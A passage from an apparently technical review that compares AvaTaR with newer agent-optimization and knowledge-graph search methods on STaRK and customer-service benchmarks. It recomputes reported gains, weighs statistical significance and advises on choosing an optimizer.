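The AvaTaR paper also reports how the programs optimized on synthetic queries performed on STaRK's human-written ones. The table adds the Claude 3 reranker's results on these human-written queries, which are in the STaRK paper by Wu and colleagues but not in the AvaTaR paper.

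| Hit@1 (%) | Amazon | MAG | Prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline in the AvaTaR paper | 49.38 | 28.57 | 24.49 |
| Claude 3 reranker | 53.09 | 38.10 | 28.57 |
| AvaTaR | 58.32 | 33.33 | 33.03 |
| AvaTaR's gain over its best listed baseline | 18.1% | 16.7% | 34.9% |
| AvaTaR's gain over the reranker | 9.9% | −12.5% | 15.6% |

The paper reports an average gain of 20.9% over the listed baselines, but recomputing it from the scores gives 23.2%, so the reported figure is too low. The average gain over the reranker is only 4.3%, and AvaTaR scores lower than the reranker on MAG. That difference is four queries out of 84, too few to establish that the reranker is better.

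On Prime, the methods were again scored on different numbers of queries. The embedding baselines' scores are fractions of 98, the count given earlier for this set, so 24.49% is 24/98. AvaTaR's 33.03% is 36/109. Wu and colleagues also give 109 as the number of human-written Prime queries, which would bring the total for all three sets to 274. AvaTaR would still lead the best listed baseline if that baseline had answered all 11 extra queries correctly, since it would then have scored 35/109, or 32.1%. The reranker could have overtaken AvaTaR, because with all 11 correct it would have scored 39/109, or 35.8%.

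### How to judge a claim like this one

Someone deciding whether to use an optimizer like AvaTaR can avoid most of these problems with a modest experiment:

1. Set aside test queries before starting, and use them only once, after choosing the program and all the settings. Include some queries from real users. If the validation score is far above the test score, trust the test score.

2. Give every method the same backbone model, tools and training queries, and a similar budget for model calls. One rival should write as many programs as the optimizer does, without its advice, and keep the best. To test the value of contrast, add a version that sees only failures.

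3. Include a strong simple method. For search, that means a keyword search and a language-model reranker. If the optimizer cannot beat them, its extra complexity has bought nothing.

4. Run the whole optimization several times with different random batches, and report the average and the spread. Rerunning only the finished program misses the variation in how good a program each run produces.

5. Compare the methods on the same queries, and count how often exactly one of them is right. If that happens on a share d of n queries, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(d/n). With 400 queries and d = 0.25, it is 2.5 points, so a lead of five points is about the smallest that deserves much confidence. Report the lead in points and in numbers of queries, because a relative gain can make half a question look like 25%.

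## Choosing a way to improve an agent in 2026

Newer agents score far higher on STaRK than AvaTaR did, and some use no optimization loop. It is worth testing a current model with good tools and a plain prompt before choosing an optimizer.

### Whether an agent needs optimizing

In *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026), Bai, Wang and Zhang exported STaRK's three knowledge bases as text files and let an agent search them. For each query, the agent wrote Python programs, read the results and revised the code. Bai, Wang and Zhang call this direct knowledge graph interaction, or DKGI.

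An earlier agent, ARK, has two search tools: a keyword search over the whole graph and a function that lists an entity's neighbors. Polonuer, Vittor and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration with Adaptive Breadth-Depth Retrieval*. They run three copies of ARK in parallel and combine the results by vote. Neither agent trains on STaRK's labeled queries, but GRASP, the best of the trained systems in the comparison by Bai and colleagues, does. GRASP combines a graph-database query with a trained retriever and a fine-tuned reranker.

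| Hit@1 (%) | Amazon | MAG | Prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| AvaTaR (Claude 3 Opus) | 49.9 | 44.4 | 18.4 |
| ARK (GPT-4.1) | 55.8 | 73.4 | 48.2 |
| GRASP | 71.2 | 82.8 | 67.8 |
| DKGI (GPT-6 Luna) | 57.8 | 88.0 | 63.8 |
| DKGI (GPT-6 Astra) | 79.4 | 91.8 | 74.5 |

The systems use different models, tools and budgets, so these scores are not a test of AvaTaR's idea. Bai and colleagues copied AvaTaR's results from its paper and did not rerun the system with a newer model. Still, a user who wants good search results today has little reason to start with the 2024 AvaTaR system.

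To separate some of the causes, Bai and colleagues ran a comparison on 710 test queries. They varied what the agent could do and kept the model (GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's lightweight model) and the budget fixed.

| What the agent could use | Overall Hit@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Search and lookup tools | 47.7 |
| The same tools plus one that lists neighbors | 72.8 |
| All of those tools, called from Python code | 74.2 |
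| Graph files, with shell commands only | 68.3 |
| Graph files, with one Python program per query | 69.0 |
| Graph files, with Python over several turns | 75.2 |

The neighbor tool helped most, adding 25 points. Polonuer and colleagues found the same when they removed it from ARK, whose Hit@1 on MAG fell from 79.2% to 30.5%. Better instructions are unlikely to make up for the lack of such a tool. AvaTaR's published scores average about 35% over all test queries, so GPT-6 Luna with four ordinary tools already achieves most of DKGI's lead over AvaTaR.

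Access to the files helps with queries that involve many entities. One query was for papers on data-quality algorithms from the University of the Balearic Islands. The neighbor tool returns at most 20 of the university's 66 researchers, and in one run the agent never came across the right paper. With the files, its code collected all 236 papers by the 66 researchers and picked out the ones in the data-quality field.

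The comparison is also relevant to AvaTaR, which uses one program for many queries. Limiting the agent to one Python program per query lowered its score by 6.2 points. If two setups differ in success on 10% to 20% of the 710 queries, the standard error of the difference is between 1.2 and 1.7 points, so this drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2.4-point lead of revised code over ordinary tools could be. AvaTaR's retrieval program is even more restricted because the actor writes it before seeing the query, but AvaTaR revises the program over many rounds using labeled queries, which DKGI does not. The experiment suggests that a fixed program lowers performance, but it can't show how large the effect is for AvaTaR.

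Some of the newer scores also reflect facts the models learned in training. GPT-6 Luna's first answer was correct for 20.9% of Prime queries without access to the graph, which is higher than AvaTaR's score with the graph. On MAG, Luna's first answer was correct for only 2.3% of queries. DKGI still scored 56.9% on the Prime queries that Luna could not answer without the graph, so this prior knowledge explains little of DKGI's lead over AvaTaR. Bai and colleagues ran this test only with Luna, and Astra may be able to answer more queries without the graph.

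An untrained agent may still have been tuned. Bai and colleagues chose their prompt by comparing versions on validation queries. When they replaced an instruction that mentioned Python with one that recommended only a text-search command, the share of shell commands that ran Python fell from 51% to 1.5%. A new ranking instruction raised Recall@20 from 61.9% to 71.3% but lowered Hit@1 by 2.3 points. Wording still matters a great deal with a strong model, and a prompt optimizer automates the search for good wording.

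Cost and speed are also reasons to keep looking. The Astra agent costs $0.42 per query and takes a median of 139 seconds. Luna costs half a cent but takes 273 seconds, which is longer than most shoppers would wait for search results.

### What the newer optimizers edit

GEPA and SIMBA, both available in DSPy, rewrite an agent's prompts. Optimas, which Wu presents in her thesis, adjusts all the components of a larger system. AT-AT (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues at Netflix, 2026) edits the tools and leaves the agent unchanged.

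| Method | What it edits | Evidence it uses | How it selects a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AvaTaR | One agent's program or instructions | Queries that scored well and badly | Highest score on a small set of queries |
| GEPA | Prompts and other text | Trajectories, with written feedback | A varied pool, scored query by query |
| SIMBA | Rules and worked examples in prompts | Several runs of the same query | Average score on the training queries |
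| Optimas | Prompts, model weights, settings and model choices | Estimates of each component's contribution | Highest estimated contribution |
| AT-AT | Tool descriptions and code | Past runs, failed and passing | One set of edits, checked only for validity |

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) shows a model the trajectories from a small batch of queries, three by default, and asks for a better prompt. According to DSPy, the user's metric can return a written explanation along with the score. For a search agent, the explanation could be "the correct paper was never among the candidates". AvaTaR's comparator gets no such explanation and has to infer why a query failed from the program, the queries and their scores. Without written feedback, GEPA has only the trajectories and scores to learn from, so how much more it can learn depends largely on the effort put into writing a good metric.

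GEPA's way of selecting prompts also differs from AvaTaR's. Suppose that three prompts have these results on three validation queries:

| Prompt | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

B and C have the same average score, so a ranking by average does not separate them. GEPA keeps B because it is the only prompt that solves query 3, and drops C because A does at least as well as C on every query. It then picks prompts at random from those it kept to develop further, and can merge two good ones. This helps keep a strategy that works only for an unusual kind of query, which could drop off AvaTaR's list of five top-scoring programs.

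By default, SIMBA runs each of 32 training queries six times, drawing on a pool of earlier versions of the agent. It then ranks the queries by the gap between their best and worst runs. For those with the largest gaps, it either has a model write a new rule or adds a successful run to the prompt as an example. According to DSPy's source code, SIMBA chooses the final version of the agent using scores from the full training set, so a user needs separate test queries to measure the gain.

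A DSPy tutorial uses SIMBA to optimize a GPT-4o agent on ToolHop, a set of questions that each come with their own tools. After optimization on 100 questions, the agent's accuracy on 300 others rose from 35.0% to 60.7%. That is 77 more correct answers, far too many to attribute to the choice of questions. But the tutorial reports only one run and doesn't compare SIMBA with another optimizer. It also limits the agent to five steps and requires answers to match exactly, so some of the gain may come from learning to finish in time and format answers correctly. With the tutorial's settings, SIMBA can run the agent about 5,700 times during optimization.

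Optimas responds to limitations that Wu sees in AvaTaR. In her February 2026 thesis, she notes that AvaTaR has a fixed two-agent design and no guarantee of convergence. She also warns that improving one agent may not improve the larger system it belongs to. For example, an agent that interprets queries perfectly can still fail if it passes them to a badly configured search component.

For each component, Optimas trains a local reward function, a model that estimates how much the component's output contributes to the final result. It then improves each component to raise its local reward, using reinforcement learning for model weights and search for prompts or settings. It updates the reward functions as the components change, so that a higher local reward continues to mean a better overall result. This reduces the number of times the whole system has to run. Wu proves that the method converges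 under certain conditions and applies it to five systems, including STaRK search and code generation. For a single agent with one prompt, though, training a reward model seems like a lot of added complexity.

### Editing the tools instead of the agent

AT-AT uses a coding agent as the optimizer, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7 in the main experiments. The first message it receives contains transcripts from all the failing tasks and up to three passing ones, each cut to 4,000 characters, and it can open the full transcripts as files. It then edits the tools' descriptions and code. The edits must pass a syntax check, but AT-AT does not rerun the customer-service agent to see whether they help.

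Ravichandran and colleagues tested the edited tools on simulated customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench-verified benchmark. A GPT-4.1 agent attempted each held-out task 30 times with the original tools and 30 times with the edited ones. They compared the two sets of runs with a permutation test, which randomly swaps the "original" and "edited" labels on paired runs many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

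| Domain | Original tools (%) | AT-AT's tools (%) | Change in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.17 | 59.17 | +7.00 | 0.23 |
| Retail | 77.00 | 74.67 | −2.33 | 0.23 |
| Telecom | 29.50 | 36.75 | +7.25 | 0.003 |

Only the Telecom gain is statistically significant. The Airline gain is almost as large, but judging by the scores, there were about 20 Airline tasks and 40 Telecom tasks, so a few tasks could account for the Airline gain. Repeating a task 30 times gives a precise score for that task but does not make up for having few tasks.

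One of the Telecom edits shows how a better tool can help. A customer with three phone lines had used up the data on one of them. The original lookup tool returned all three lines, and in one run the agent checked the wrong one and found no problem. AT-AT added a tool that finds a line by its phone number. A version of AT-AT that could edit only descriptions reached 31.17% on Telecom, but it also had no transcripts in its first message, which may have lowered its score.

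None of the seven optimizer setups in the main comparison improved Retail. Ravichandran and colleagues had a model audit 24 failed runs per domain. It attributed most of the Retail failures to reasoning errors that occurred even though the tools had returned the right information, and estimated that better tool code could fix failures in 3.1% of Retail runs and 8.9% of Telecom runs. These estimates are rough. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the optimizer, AT-AT raised the Telecom score by 18 points, about twice the audit's estimate, but it also more than doubled the cost of each run.

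The comparison with GEPA is less informative because Ravichandran and colleagues limited GEPA to one reflection step to match the other methods, although it is designed to build up a pool of prompts over many steps. On Retail, GEPA returned the original tools unchanged, and they scored 0.92 points lower when tested again. Scores can vary that much by chance, even with 30 trials per task.

AT-AT's edits have not yet proved useful across many agents. When Ravichandran and colleagues optimized the tools using runs from five models, the average score rose by 1.7 points on Airline and 2.6 on Retail, and fell by 0.8 on Telecom. None of these changes was significant. They also edited tool descriptions on three of Netflix's production servers. Tool calls and costs fell on all three, but the pass rate improved on only one, from six to eight of 11 tasks. Each method in the study produced just one set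 of tools per setting, so another run of AT-AT could do better or worse.

### Do successes teach more than failures alone?

The AvaTaR paper left this question open. The newer methods use successes too, but not always for contrast. AT-AT prompts the coding agent to read passing runs so that its edits don't break what already works. SIMBA can copy a successful run into the prompt as an example. GEPA relies more on failures. DSPy describes GEPA's reflection step as an analysis of failed examples.

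None of these experiments shows how much the successful runs contribute. AT-AT scored 36.75% on Telecom with past runs and 30.42% without them, so the runs probably helped, but Ravichandran and colleagues did not test a version given only failed runs. DSPy's SIMBA tutorial compares the optimized agent only with the original. These results are compatible with a benefit from comparing successes with failures, but they would look much the same if only the failures helped.

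SIMBA compares runs of the same query, so its comparisons are easier to interpret than AvaTaR's. DeepEval's *SIMBA*, a guide to another version of the method, argues that runs with mixed outcomes carry the most information about what a prompt should change. But SIMBA needs at least one good run. If an agent solves a query 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in six runs is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The swim-fin agent, whose scores were always zero, might never succeed. AvaTaR could still learn from that query by comparing it with others that went well.

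It makes sense for users to include successful runs as well as failures, because those runs already exist and can show when a change does harm. However, the evidence for contrastive reasoning is too weak to justify choosing one optimizer over another on that basis.

### Which method suits which situation

The best way to start is to read a few dozen failed runs from a current model. If the agent never received the information it needed, the tools are the problem. A developer can often fix an obvious gap by hand, such as a missing neighbor search or a result limit of 20. An optimizer like AvaTaR is worth trying when there are many tools and plenty of logged runs. Its edits cost between $2 and $11 per domain in the main tests. The method doesn't check whether its edits help, so they need a proper test before release.

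If the tools returned the right information and the agent used it badly, a prompt optimizer is a better fit. GEPA suits tasks where the metric can include a description of what went wrong, such as a failed software test or a missed requirement. SIMBA suits an agent that succeeds on some attempts at a query and fails on others. Either is easier to adopt than AvaTaR, whose DSPy version is no longer in the main documentation.

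The number of labeled examples also limits the choice. For only about ten examples, DSPy recommends BootstrapFewShot, a simpler optimizer that adds successful examples to the prompt. For prompt optimization in general, DSPy suggests aiming for at least 300 examples, with 20% for training and 80% for validation. Its GEPA documentation instead recommends a large training set and the smallest validation set that still represents the real task. GEPA users should probably follow this more specific advice.

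Tuning each prompt separately can waste effort when a system's components depend on one another. Optimas is designed for such systems, but it needs a reliable overall score and enough traffic to justify training its reward functions.

If an agent already works but costs too much to run, one option is to train a smaller model to imitate it. Polonuer and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate ARK's tool calls, using up to 6,000 queries per knowledge base and no answer labels. The smaller model scored 55.0% on Amazon, close to ARK's 55.8%, but only 31.9% on Prime, compared with ARK's 48.2%. Training took about five hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. With a tenth of the queries, training took 30 minutes and produced roughly half of the improvement.

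AvaTaR's approach still makes sense for a high-volume service that handles similar queries, such as product search within one category. There, a program that engineers can read and test may be worth some loss of accuracy. The right baseline is a program that a current coding model writes in a few attempts, scored on the same queries.
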